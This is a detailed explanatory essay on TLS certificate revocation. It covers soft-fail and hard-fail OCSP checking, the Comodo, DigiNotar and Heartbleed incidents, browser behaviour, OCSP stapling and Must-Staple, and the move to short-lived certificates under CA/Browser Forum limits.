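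When all ten attackers block the check, hard-fail refuses about 1,000 good connections for every attack it stops, so it would be worth adopting only if a successful attack did more than 1,000 times as much harm as a refused connection. That is plausible for a bank's login page but less so for a news article. The ratio depends heavily on how often responders fail. At a failure rate of 0.027%, like that of the tenth-best responder in Netcraft's 2013 ranking, hard-fail would refuse about 27 good connections per attack stopped.

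Ordinary failure rates could also be much higher than 1%. The blog Insufficient Coffee (2020) reported that 9.9% of OCSP queries timed out in Nightly, the test version of Firefox. At that rate, hard-fail would refuse about 99,000 good connections in the example. That number is probably too high, because Firefox's limit was one second and a hard-fail browser could wait longer.

### Gibson's defence of checking

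Steve Gibson, who runs the software company Gibson Research Corporation (GRC), disputed Langley's conclusion within days. In GRC's *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Chrome's CRLSets*, he agreed that a well-placed attacker could block a check, but accused Langley of rejecting a useful safeguard because it was imperfect. He argued that a soft-fail check would still stop attackers who were not in a position to block it. After Google announced that Chrome would stop making online checks, Microsoft's *The Value of Certificate Revocation Lists (CRLs) in a PKI* recommended that users of Internet Explorer 8 and 9 keep theirs switched on.

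In GRC's *The case for “OCSP Must-Staple”*, Gibson wrote that he had always used Firefox's hard-fail setting and had never seen it refuse a good site. This is some evidence that hard-fail was practical by 2014. If 1% of checks had failed independently, he would almost certainly have seen an error within 1,000 checks, so the responders and networks he used must have been much more reliable than that.

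Mozilla's own tests had gone worse. In *Why is security.OCSP.require option set to false by default?*, an October 2009 Mozilla mailing list discussion, one participant explained that the strict setting had made too many sites unreachable. Some CAs put a responder's address in their certificates without supporting OCSP. Users and site owners blamed Firefox because the same sites opened in Internet Explorer. The participant added that the largest CAs had since improved their systems, which may explain part of the difference from Gibson's experience.

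Gibson's main example in defence of soft-fail involved a stored CRL. Suppose a browser downloads a CA's list on Monday, and the list includes a stolen certificate. On Tuesday, an attacker intercepts the user's connection and presents that certificate. Even if the attacker blocks new traffic, the browser finds the serial number in its stored copy and refuses the connection. In a 2014 episode of his podcast (Security Now, *Transcript of Episode #453*), Gibson imagined a user who visits Amazon one day and is protected from a stolen Amazon certificate the next. He said that CAs generally published a new list every day and let browsers keep each one for a week.

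Langley answered in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers were unlikely to have the certificate revocation list (CRL), because they preferred OCSP. He knew of one obscure exception, the Windows component that Internet Explorer and Chrome used to check certificates, which would download a CRL once it had stored at least 50 OCSP responses for the same CA certificate. Cloudflare was spending half a million dollars a month on delivering CRLs, and Langley suspected that this component was responsible for most of the traffic.

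Even then, the browser might have the wrong part of the list. CAs split their CRLs to avoid large bandwidth bills, and each certificate contains the address of the part that covers it. After a theft, Amazon would replace its certificate, and the new one would probably point to a different part. A browser that visited the real Amazon would then download a part that did not include the stolen certificate. Gibson had described this practice on Security Now as a sensible way to make downloads smaller, and used 50 parts as an illustration. If a CA spread its revocations evenly over 50 parts and a browser had stored one at random, it would have a 2% chance of having the right one.

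A stored copy of a CRL can also help the attacker. A browser that downloaded the CRL just before the revocation may rely on the old copy until it expires, as Gibson acknowledged on his podcast. Netcraft described a CRL that browsers could keep for up to six months, so the site's most frequent visitors might continue using the site for weeks or months after the revocation.

Langley had the stronger argument for the browsers of 2014. He did not dispute that a stored list would stop the attacker if it contained the right entry, but he said Gibson's example was really an argument for downloading revocations in advance, which Chrome already did on a small scale.

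### Signed programs

Langley made an exception for code signing, in which a developer signs a program so that users' computers can check where it came from. An attacker with a stolen signing certificate can email a malicious program to a victim anywhere in the world without intercepting any traffic, and so usually cannot block the victim's query to the OCSP responder. Langley wrote on ImperialViolet that even a soft-fail check then makes the attack substantially harder, because the attacker has to intercept the victim's OCSP traffic as well as send an email.

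In this case, P(check completes | attack) is close to the ordinary completion rate. If the ten attacks in the invented example were emailed programs, soft-fail would stop about 9.9 of them on average. Hard-fail would also stop the remaining 0.1, but it would refuse about 10,000 good programs, or roughly 100,000 for each additional attack stopped. Soft-fail is therefore nearly as effective as hard-fail against an attacker who relies on email, though it does nothing against one on a café's Wi-Fi network.

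The protection still depends on the CA revoking the certificate before the victim opens the file, and on the victim's computer being online. Koschuch and Wagner also tested signed files with both OCSP and CRLs blocked. An Adobe Flash Player installer ran without a warning. Outlook 2010 showed an email's signature as valid and mentioned only in the details that it could not verify the signature. For a signed PDF, the signature's status changed to "unknown", the only result that made the failed check clear to the user.

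### Is "useless" too strong?

"Useless" is a fair description of soft-fail against attackers near the user and governments that control a country's links, since they can block every online check. It is too strong for websites in general, and Langley allowed some exceptions. In his 2012 mailing-list reply, he mentioned a website with several connections to the internet and an attacker in front of only one of them. If no CA used that connection when testing who controlled the site, the attacker could neither get a new certificate nor block the check. He thought having to invent such cases only showed how little the checks were worth.

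Gibson gave a less contrived example on Security Now, in which an attacker in Russia plants one false DNS record. Suppose the record is in a single internet provider's DNS server and redirects the provider's customers from a bank's website to an impostor. A CA that uses other DNS servers still sees the real site, so the attacker cannot pass its test and needs a stolen certificate. The customers' browsers can still reach the responder, and they refuse the certificate once any saved "good" response has expired. The attacker could try to plant a false record for the responder too. Gibson thought this would be much more difficult, though an attacker who had succeeded once might well succeed again.

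Soft-fail also stops attackers who could block the check but do not think to. There are probably few of them, because blocking a query is easy compared with stealing a private key.

Langley and Gibson argued from scenarios rather than counts of real attacks, so their exchange does not establish how often a check would have completed during an attack. Even a small benefit might justify the checks if they did not delay users and reduce their privacy. If one of the ten attackers in the invented example could not block the check, soft-fail would stop about one attack per million connections. If each check took a tenth of a second, users would wait about 28 hours in total across those million connections. A bank might accept that delay to prevent one theft, whereas a browser maker whose users mostly open ordinary pages might not.

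## What happened when certificates had to be revoked at scale?

Three events between 2011 and 2014 showed what CAs, website owners and browser makers did when they had to revoke certificates. To protect a user under attack, someone had to get the certificate revoked, the user's browser had to check its status, and the browser had to refuse the connection if the attacker blocked the response, which is the only one of these steps that soft-fail omits.

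### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo let partner companies vet certificate applicants on its behalf. On 15 March 2011, an attacker took over one partner's account and used it to request nine certificates, which Comodo issued between 6 and 8 pm. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) lists the names on them, including www.google.com, mail.google.com, login.yahoo.com, login.live.com, login.skype.com and Firefox's own site for add-ons. Comodo caught the fraud almost immediately through an internal check and revoked all nine certificates by both CRL and OCSP.

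The known harm was small. According to eWEEK's *Comodo's SSL Certification Attack Only One Step in a Larger Attack*, the attacker was confirmed to have received only one certificate before Comodo suspended the account, and would still have had to redirect users to a fake site. Mozilla reported that Comodo had seen only two OCSP queries about the certificates, and Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) found no sign of attempted use after revocation. These logs can't rule out use of the certificates, because a query that an attacker blocks never reaches the CA.

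Comodo revoked the certificates quickly, but browser makers still shipped updates that rejected them without any online check. Firefox did not treat a failed OCSP check as fatal, and Mozilla wanted to be sure the certificates would never work, even for an attacker who controlled the victim's network.

*SSL CA compromise in the wild* (Abalea, 2011) quotes a message about the updates from Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland. As far as Gutmann knew, every browser maker had built the certificate rejections into its software, which he took as evidence that "not one single vendor trusts the mechanisms" intended for such certificates. He advised anyone who really cared about a certificate's status to use something other than CRLs or OCSP. The browser makers had not abandoned online checks, but they would not rely on them against an attacker who might control the network.

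The updates also raised a practical problem. In *Kicking the hornets' nest*, a discussion that Koski (2011) began on a Mozilla mailing list, István Zsolt Berta asked why the CA could not fix the mistake alone by revoking the certificates. He argued that CAs would make more mistakes and that patching the world's browsers after each one would not scale. Nigg blamed browser makers for not enforcing the checks. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, asked which websites would get an emergency update if a thief stole their keys, and which would have to depend on ordinary revocation. Comodo's nine certificates named some of the best-known sites on the web, but a small shop was unlikely to get a Firefox update for its own stolen keys. Browser makers later replaced most of these updates with revocation lists sent in advance.

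### DigiNotar, summer 2011

The break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar was far worse. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that the intruder left traces from June 2011 onwards and created 531 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar discovered them in batches. The *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, records that DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates on 19 July, another 129 by 21 July and 75 more on 27 July, or 332 of the 531 in all.

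By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a wildcard certificate for google.com, which was also valid for Google's subdomains. Somebody posted the certificate publicly on 28 August, and DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. By then, according to Fox-IT, attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, and may have obtained their Google login details. The interim report gives the revocation date as 29 July, which is almost certainly a slip, since it conflicts with Fox-IT's later account.

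The figure of 300,000 comes from DigiNotar's own OCSP logs. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's summary, 300,000 different internet addresses checked the certificate with DigiNotar's responder between 4 and 29 August, and more than 99% of them were in Iran. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, also treats the logs as a guide to the number of users. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")* warns that the logs give a very limited picture. Several people may share an address, one person may use several addresses, and a browser that never checked would leave no trace.

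The logs show that the attackers let a very large number of revocation checks through. They had no need to block the checks while the certificate remained unrevoked, because even a hard-fail browser would have accepted the certificate. The interception succeeded for weeks and did not depend on soft-fail during that time.

Hard-fail would not have made the emergency updates unnecessary either. Parts of DigiNotar's logs were missing, so it did not know which certificates the intruder had created and could not revoke them all. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, the intruder had also obtained certificates for Yahoo, Mozilla and other important names. The missing records were enough reason to take the safest remedy, which was to stop trusting the CA entirely by removing its root certificate from each browser's built-in set. Clausing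 (2012), in *Chrome to stop checking Certificate Revocation List (CRL)?*, recalled that major browser makers had done this after the highest-profile breaches, partly because browsers fail open.

### Heartbleed and the owners who did not revoke

Heartbleed was a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server read up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time, which might include its private key. OpenSSL did not log the messages used in the attack, so the server's owner could not tell whether anyone had stolen the key and had to assume that someone had.

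The bug became public on 7 April 2014, after two years in released software. Owners of vulnerable servers had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate for a new key, and have the old certificate revoked. Netcraft counted more than 80,000 revocations in the following week, but that count is hard to interpret without knowing how many certificates should have been revoked.

Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues estimated that number in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They used roughly weekly scans of the internet from October 2013 to April 2014 and kept only the valid certificates for the million most popular websites. A patched server no longer showed the bug, so they inferred past vulnerability from the optional features it supported. This method identified 98.1% of the servers that another team had found vulnerable in April.

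They found 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. By 30 April, owners had replaced 26.7% of them, and CAs had revoked fewer than 13%. The response was also fading. The share still unrevoked x days after the announcement roughly followed

0.830 + 0.179e^(−0.073x)

The second term halves about every nine and a half days. If the curve had continued, about 83% of the certificates would have expired without being revoked, though three weeks of data are weak evidence for such a forecast.

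Many owners replaced their certificates without revoking the old ones. Zhang and colleagues identified 36,781 certificates that owners had probably replaced because of Heartbleed, and in 60% of these cases the old certificate remained unrevoked. A thief who had copied its key could still present it. If nobody revoked them later, a fifth of these unrevoked certificates would stay valid for at least two more years. Some owners requested a new certificate for the same key, which gave no protection against anyone who had copied that key.

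The CAs' publishing schedules do not explain the delay. Zhang and colleagues found that CAs had signed 95% of the CRLs within the previous 24 hours, so they could have added new entries daily. Revocations dropped on each of the first three weekends, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. A single company could noticeably change the total. On 16 April, 19,384 certificates for Cloudflare's customers were revoked at once.

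Zhang and colleagues also asked a few system administrators what they had done, and seven replied. Most had installed the fix, but many had neither replaced nor revoked their certificates. Some thought their servers were not sensitive enough to justify the work. Others believed they were safe because they had fixed the software quickly, although the bug had exposed their keys for up to two years before that. Seven replies are too few to show how common these views were, but none of the reported reasons involved browsers ignoring revocation.

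These figures measure missed precautions rather than stolen keys. Zhang and colleagues mention a parallel study that searched old traffic records and found no evidence that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before the announcement. But because so few certificates had been revoked, even perfect hard-fail checking at the end of April would have blocked fewer than 13% of the certificates with stolen keys, assuming thefts were spread evenly across the vulnerable servers.

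Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) studied a longer period in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They collected about five million valid website certificates from 74 scans between October 2013 and March 2015, and downloaded the CAs' 2,800 CRLs daily for the last six months of that period. By March 2015, CAs had revoked more than 8% of all unexpired certificates, compared with just over 1% before Heartbleed. Under 1% of the certificates that servers were still presenting had been revoked.

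The two percentages differ because most revoked certificates had gone out of use. A user would encounter a revoked certificate only from an attacker or from a server whose owner had forgotten to replace it. Liu and colleagues found revoked certificates still in use at Apple, Adobe and the US government's trade department. Tiemann's claim that revoked certificates were rare therefore held for certificates in use, even after Heartbleed.

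### Browsers that did not ask

Liu and colleagues also tested whether browsers would detect a revocation. They created 244 test cases with certificates they controlled, varying which certificate in the chain was revoked and whether its status was available by CRL, OCSP or both. They opened the test sites in 30 combinations of browser and operating system, using default settings. In some tests, the status was unavailable because, for example, the revocation server's name did not exist or the server never replied.

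The table gives the results for an ordinary website's own certificate, when an intermediate had signed it.

| Browser | Did it ask about revocation? | What did it do without an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | No | Not applicable |
| Firefox 40 | Only by OCSP | Accepted |
| Opera 12 and 31 | Yes | Accepted |
| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 7 to 9 | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Asked the user |
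| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Rejected |
| Mobile browsers on iOS, Android and Windows Phone | No | Not applicable |

Chrome made online checks for extended validation (EV) certificates, which require the CA to verify the owner's identity more fully, and otherwise relied mainly on a short list of revoked certificates supplied by Google. Liu and colleagues could not test Firefox on Android, but the mobile browsers they tested did not check even EV certificates. On Android, Chrome and the built-in browser accepted a certificate even when the website delivered a signed "revoked" answer. Liu and colleagues thought mobile browser makers had deliberately skipped the checks to save users' bandwidth.

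Kiyawat (2014) had reached similar conclusions a year earlier in a Northeastern University master's thesis, *Do Web Browsers Obey Best Practices When Validating Digital Certificates?* Kiyawat tested Chrome and Firefox on Windows, Ubuntu and Android with 26 kinds of faulty certificate. Neither browser consistently checked CRLs, and their mobile versions were less secure than the desktop ones. Internet Explorer tried OCSP first and then the CRL. The thesis supports the Liu study but doesn't independently confirm it, because the thesis supervisor, Christo Wilson, also worked on that study.

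On 30 April 2013, the CA RSA revoked an intermediate certificate behind McAfee's online shop. Netcraft's *How certificate revocation (doesn't) work in practice* reports that the shop was still using it more than a week later, and Netcraft could find no public complaint. Browsers could learn of the revocation only from a CRL, which Firefox did not download for such sites and Chrome did not download by default. The mobile versions of Chrome and Safari also gave no warning. Internet Explorer and Opera blocked the shop unless they had an old copy of the CRL.

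In these cases, hard-fail would make no difference unless the browser also started checking revocation status. A browser can also receive a "revoked" response and still open the site. Netcraft found that Chrome on Linux did this for some EV certificates, removing only the indicator of the fuller identity check. Google classed the bug as low severity.

### Browsers that asked and ignored silence

Soft-fail directly explains only the cases in which a browser requested a certificate's revocation status, received no answer and continued connecting. The table shows this behaviour in Firefox, Opera, Safari and older versions of Internet Explorer. Internet Explorer 11 was the exception. It could not fall back on a CRL here, although it could in Koschuch and Wagner's tests.

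Browsers were sometimes stricter about intermediate certificates, which a thief can use to create certificates for any website. Liu and colleagues found that Safari, Opera 31, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Windows refused a connection if they could not get the CRL for the first intermediate in the chain. So browser makers had accepted a limited form of hard-fail by 2015, although Firefox did not check whether intermediates had been revoked when it connected to ordinary sites.

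Accepting a certificate when the revocation check gets no response does no harm if nobody is blocking the response. Netcraft's example was a certificate for a misleading name such as paypol.com, where the fraudster owns the site and does not need to intercept anyone's traffic. Soft-fail mattered most in the Comodo case. The CA had revoked the certificates and many browsers would have checked their status, but browser makers issued updates because an attacker might block the response.

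Soft-fail may also have contributed indirectly to the other failures. Liu and colleagues describe a circular problem in which certificate owners see little reason to revoke because browsers rarely check, and browser makers see little reason to check because owners rarely revoke. Google had cited the weakness of soft-fail as a reason for dropping most online checks in Chrome. It is less certain that soft-fail discouraged owners from revoking, since the administrators in the Heartbleed survey gave other reasons for doing nothing.

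### Did attackers actually block the checks?

The evidence from these incidents includes no recorded case of an attacker blocking a revocation check. Langley's 2011 proxy test and the Liu study show that blocking would have worked against many browsers, but the researchers made the checks fail themselves. Comodo saw few OCSP queries, which is as consistent with an unused certificate as with a blocked check. The DigiNotar logs record only checks that got through. The Heartbleed studies counted certificates and did not observe users' connections.

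In the discussion that Koski began, Tiemann said the emergency updates were prompted by the fear that a national government might redirect traffic and block OCSP for millions of people. Another participant, Ian G, asked whether there had ever been any evidence of that. Browser makers had good reason to guard against such an attack, but their precautions are not evidence that one took place.

The known incidents may also be unrepresentative. Gutmann argued in the same discussion that most public CA failures had involved people who wanted to make a point and disclosed what they had done. Attackers who kept quiet would be harder to find, especially if they blocked the revocation checks, because the CA's logs would have no record of them. An investigator would need records from the victim's computer or network, where a blocked query could look like an ordinary timeout.

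## Can the website supply the proof that its certificate is good?

A website can prove that its certificate is still good by stapling, which means sending visitors a signed OCSP response from its CA along with the certificate. The browser then doesn't have to contact the CA while the user waits, which removes most of the practical drawbacks of online checks. But stapling alone leaves soft-fail in place, since a thief impersonating the site can leave out the response. To stop the thief, the browser has to reject certificates that arrive without current proof. Some CAs and Mozilla tried this with Must-Staple, a marker that few certificates ever contained. CAs and browser makers are now getting a similar effect by making certificates expire sooner.

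### How stapling works

A browser can rely on a response that comes from the website itself because the CA has signed it, so the website cannot alter it. With a well-designed server, the process is as follows:

1. Before any visitor arrives, the server asks the CA's responder about its own certificate.
2. The server checks the signed response and stores it.
3. A browser connects and indicates in its first message that it accepts stapled responses.
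4. The server sends its certificate and the stored response during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection.
5. The browser checks the response as it would check one received directly from the CA.
6. The server fetches a new response before the old one expires. If the responder is down, the server keeps the old response and tries again later.

The browser makes no separate request, so a slow responder doesn't delay the page. Sullivan reported that Cloudflare's stapling made connections up to 30% faster in some cases. Stapling also protects visitors' privacy, since only the website's server contacts the CA. Short responder outages are harmless because the server can keep sending its stored response, which is typically valid for about a week. Stapling could also help with captive portals, since a hotel's sign-in page could send its own response to a browser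 that can't yet reach the internet.

These benefits depend on the server fetching responses early. When Cloudflare introduced stapling in 2012, its servers requested a response only after a visitor had connected, so that visitor received none. This happened in every region where Cloudflare stored data, and again whenever a response expired. As the company added locations, the share of connections with a stapled response fell. Cloudflare then began fetching responses centrally, before they were needed, and distributing them to all its servers. Sullivan reported that more than 99.9% of connections now included a stapled response.

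Stapling became fairly common. In April 2018, according to Chung and colleagues, about 35% of the popular websites whose certificates supported OCSP used it. Cloudflare caused a sudden jump in mid-2017, when the number of domains stapling with its certificates rose from 11,675 to 78,907 in four weeks. But an extension that let servers send responses for intermediate certificates too had not been widely adopted.

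### What a thief can still do

Suppose a thief copies a website's private key and plans to impersonate the site on a café's Wi-Fi network. That day, the thief asks the responder about the certificate and saves the "good" response, which is valid for seven days. The owner discovers the theft a day later, and the CA revokes the certificate. For the next six days, the thief can carry out a replay attack by stapling the saved response. Even a hard-fail browser will accept the certificate, because the response's signature and dates are valid.

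Once the saved response expires, the thief stops sending one. A soft-fail browser can't treat a missing response as suspicious, because many genuine websites don't staple either. It may load the page immediately or query the CA itself. If it queries the CA, the thief blocks the query. The revoked certificate therefore keeps working until its own expiry date.

How long a replay can last depends on the CA. In the 2018 study, 11 responders issued responses valid for more than a month, and the longest lasted 1,251 days. Another 45 responders gave no expiry date, so a browser could technically treat their responses as valid indefinitely. The CA/Browser Forum's ten-day limit now rules this out for publicly trusted website certificates.

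### How Must-Staple closes the gap

Must-Staple became an official internet specification in October 2015. The website's owner asks the CA to put a marker in the certificate that requires browsers to reject it unless it comes with a valid OCSP response. The CA signs the marker along with the rest of the certificate, so a thief can't remove it, and the attack now fails if the thief leaves out the response.

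Must-Staple is a form of hard-fail, but it depends much less on the responder than a hard-fail online check does, because the server needs to reach the responder only once every few days. If responses last seven days and the server replaces each one halfway through, the site can keep working through an outage of three and a half days. Chung and colleagues found that most of the temporary outages they recorded were far shorter, and concluded that unreliable responders need not prevent Must-Staple from being widely adopted.

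A thief can still replay a response saved before the certificate was revoked. Sullivan wrote that Must-Staple would stop a thief with a revoked certificate because the thief could not obtain a response saying the certificate was still good, but that assumes the thief had not saved one earlier. *OCSP Stapling in the Wild*, a 2017 AppSecCali conference talk, more accurately said that the thief could use the certificate until the current response expired.

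The protection also depends on somebody noticing the theft. Until the CA revokes the certificate, the thief can keep downloading new "good" responses from the responder, as anyone can. Must-Staple also doesn't protect against fraudulent certificates that lack the marker, and an intruder like the one at DigiNotar would have no reason to request the marker.

### Why Must-Staple did not spread

Chung and colleagues found the marker in only 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates in April 2018, or fewer than three in 10,000. Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of those. Just 100 certificates among the million most popular websites had it.

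Researchers tested 16 combinations of browser and operating system against a server that had a Must-Staple certificate but had stapling deliberately turned off. A browser that enforced Must-Staple would refuse to connect. All 16 requested a stapled response, but only Firefox on Windows, Mac, Linux and Android rejected the certificate when none came. Chrome, Safari, Opera, Internet Explorer, Edge and Firefox on iOS accepted it without then querying the CA, so Must-Staple gave most users no protection.

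Web server software was no better prepared. Chung and colleagues set up their own responder and tested two widely used programs. Neither stapled responses unless the administrator turned the feature on.

| Situation | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| First visitor connects | Keeps the visitor waiting while it fetches a response | Sends no response |
| Stored response expires | Keeps sending it | Fetches a new one |
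| Responder is down or returns an error | Discards the stored response, even if still valid | Keeps sending the stored response until it expires |

With a Must-Staple certificate, these faults would have caused errors in Firefox. Firefox would have blocked the first visitor to an Nginx site. Apache's faults were more serious because they removed the tolerance for outages that made Must-Staple practical. If Apache tried to refresh its response while the responder was down, it discarded a usable response, and Firefox users could not reach the site. An owner who chose Must-Staple could lose visitors even though the certificate was good, and the setting protected only Firefox users.

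Some CAs also made correct stapling difficult. Seven responders replaced their responses only when the old ones expired, so a server had no time to fetch a new response before then. Fifteen sent responses dated slightly in the future, which a browser with an accurate clock would reject as not yet valid. Sullivan described a CA whose responder could not provide responses for new certificates until long after the CA had issued them. Since January 2025, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required any CA offering OCSP for a website's certificate to have a response ready within 15 minutes of issuing the certificate.

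Google had measured some of these problems and decided against enforcing Must-Staple. In *Feature request*, a discussion about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, one participant said the project had no plans to support Must-Staple because its user metrics showed the marker was "not quite ready for prime time." Another asked whether the metrics were public. Chrome did offer Expect-Staple, which let website owners test their servers. The browser reported a missing response to the owner but still loaded the page.

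Cloudflare's figures suggest that browsers requiring websites to supply an OCSP response would refuse up to one connection in a thousand, even with a server network built to supply those responses. The real number could be much lower, because some of those connections may have involved certificates without OCSP. An ordinary site running Apache would probably do worse.

Chung and colleagues thought a few large CAs, browser makers and server developers could have fixed most of this. They doubted that browser makers would go first, since they had little reason to require responses that servers did not reliably send. Server developers also had little reason to hurry when only Firefox required those responses.

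Let's Encrypt eventually withdrew Must-Staple. According to its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, from 30 January 2025 it rejected requests from accounts that had not used the feature before, and from 7 May it rejected all requests, including renewals. It said that Must-Staple had failed to get wide browser support after many years, and that popular web servers still handled stapling in ways that created "serious risks of downtime." Only a very small percentage of its customers used the feature. Let's Encrypt was also closing its OCSP service, which would have left customers' servers with no responses to staple.

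### Short-lived certificates

A certificate that expires within days achieves much the same result without a second document. Topalovic and colleagues proposed such certificates in 2012. Langley compared them with Must-Staple on ImperialViolet in 2014, writing that if certificates were valid only for days, "revocation would take care of itself." A long-lived certificate that needs a fresh OCSP response every week and a certificate that needs replacing every week both stop working when the CA stops signing. Langley suspected that Must-Staple would be easier to introduce, though less efficient. Browser support turned out to matter more, because Must-Staple needed new code in every browser, while browsers already rejected expired certificates.

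The expiry date is part of the signed certificate, so a thief cannot remove or change it, and the browser can check it without using the network. Expiry is therefore a hard-fail check that works even when an attacker controls all the user's traffic. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the current schedule of lifetime limits, called browsers' enforcement of validity periods "incredibly reliable." It described revocation as unreliable partly because several parties must act before it protects anyone.

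Expiry also works when owners don't revoke the old certificate. If the certificates that owners replaced but didn't revoke after Heartbleed had lasted six days, they would all have expired within a week. Short lifetimes also limit how long somebody who sells a domain name can keep a valid certificate for it.

### The limits in late 2026

When the Forum's rules first took effect in 2012, a certificate could last five years. The limit fell in stages to 398 days, and the 2025 ballot, proposed by Clint Wilson of Apple, set out the next reductions. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 CAs voted in favour, five CAs abstained, and nobody voted against.

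| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Longest time a CA may rely on an earlier check of who controls the name |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The limits apply only to new certificates. A 398-day certificate issued just before the first reduction can remain valid until mid-April 2027.

Let's Encrypt is moving somewhat faster. In January 2026 it made six-day certificates available to everyone (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). They last 160 hours, which is short enough that the Forum does not require CAs to revoke them; its limit is seven days. Website owners have to choose them, and McPherrin said there were no plans to make them the default. The exception is certificates for numerical internet addresses instead of names, which must be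 short-lived because such addresses change hands more often. *Certificate Lifetime* (Hochstrasser) reports that Google's CA, Google Trust Services, can issue certificates that last as little as one day.

Most websites have not followed. The vast majority of the certificates Let's Encrypt was issuing in July 2026 still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It plans to cut the default to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days in February 2028, according to *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

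### Exposure and outages compared

A shorter certificate lifetime, L, reduces the time a thief can use a stolen key, but also the time a website can manage without its CA. Suppose that revocation information never reaches the user, and that the server replaces each certificate halfway through its lifetime, using a new key each time.

Theft is worst just after the CA issues the certificate, because the thief can then use the key for the full lifetime L. The server stops using the key after L/2, but the old certificate remains valid for another L/2. A thief who takes the key from the server can therefore use it for between L/2 and L, or three-quarters of L on average if theft is equally likely at any time. An outage is worst if it begins just as the renewal is due, when the certificate has L/2 left.

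| Certificate lifetime | Longest exposure after a theft | Longest CA outage tolerated, renewing halfway through | Longest CA outage tolerated, renewing after two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 days | 199 days | About 133 days |
| 47 days | 47 days | 23.5 days | About 16 days |
| Six days (160 hours) | 6.7 days | 3.3 days | 2.2 days |

Let's Encrypt considers it acceptable to renew a certificate after about two-thirds of its lifetime. Renewing earlier leaves more time to deal with an outage and does not lengthen the maximum exposure. A server that replaced a six-day certificate every day could survive an outage of more than five and a half days, but it would need 365 renewals a year.

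The exposure figures depend heavily on the server changing its key with each new certificate. Anyone can download a website's current certificate, so if the server keeps the same key, a thief who has stolen it can use each new certificate in turn. The figures also apply only to stolen keys. An impostor who tricks a CA into issuing a fraudulent certificate can choose the longest lifetime allowed for any certificate, even if the website itself uses six-day certificates.

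Must-Staple with seven-day responses would have given similar figures, with exposure of up to seven days and an outage margin of three and a half days. But the seven days of exposure start when the CA revokes the certificate, which may be long after the theft. A stolen six-day certificate expires within six days of the theft, whether or not anyone has noticed the theft.

### Outages, automation and load

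If an outage stops a CA from issuing certificates and lasts longer than the margin, its customers' websites will gradually go offline. If owners of six-day certificates renew halfway through and their renewal dates are evenly spread, no site fails during the first 80 hours of an outage. Half the sites have failed after 120 hours, and all of them after 160. Under a hard-fail online check, visitors without a stored answer would have seen errors within seconds. The delay gives the CA time to recover and owners time to get a certificate elsewhere. It also means that an attacker would have to flood a CA for more than three days to take any websites down.

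Recent interruptions have been much shorter than that. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026 after finding that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a newly required field. It resumed 2 hours and 28 minutes later, according to *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next* (Taylor, 2026). An incident on 17 February 2026 also forced Google Trust Services to halt issuance. These cases are too few to rule out a longer failure. Some CAs had responder outages lasting several days when soft-fail hid the consequences, and an issuance outage of that length could use up the time available to renew a six-day certificate.

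The website's renewal system is a more likely point of failure. At these lifetimes an owner needs software that renews certificates automatically, usually through the ACME protocol, and that software can break without anyone noticing until the certificate expires. Let's Encrypt warns that a program set to renew every 60 days will fail once certificates last 45 days, and recommends monitoring for missed renewals. It has also introduced a way for the CA to signal when the software should renew.

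Automated renewal can carry its own security risk. Let's Encrypt notes that its existing methods for proving control of a domain name require the renewal software to have live access to the website's server or DNS records. An intruder who takes over that software might gain more than one key. Let's Encrypt has been working on a method in which the owner sets up one permanent DNS record, so the software no longer needs that access.

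Some equipment cannot run such software. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* expects owners to replace old systems or put another server in front of them to handle the certificates, and some companies to set up private CAs for their internal systems. TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained in the 2025 vote, called the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic." According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA feared that websites unable to automate would give up HTTPS. Browsers show a fairly discreet warning for an unencrypted site but a full-page error for one with an expired certificate. An owner who cares only about keeping visitors might therefore prefer no certificate to one that might expire.

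The Forum replied that owners should already be able to replace a certificate within a day, because its rules have always required CAs to revoke within 24 hours in serious cases. It admitted that many owners did not manage their certificates that way. Regular renewal at least gives them practice for an emergency. An owner who replaces a certificate every three days will discover a broken process sooner than one who does it every six months.

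Short lifetimes also mean more work for CAs. If a website renews each certificate halfway through its lifetime, it needs about two certificates a year at 398 days, 16 at 47 days and 110 at six days. The CA must sign each one, and CAs also record new certificates in public logs so that website owners can spot any they did not request. Before six-day certificates were widely available, Feisty Duck reported that many logs had difficulty handling the load and that three had malfunctioned and shut down in a single month. But the work grows with the number of websites, while the load from online checks grew with the number of visits. Shorter lifetimes also keep CRLs smaller.

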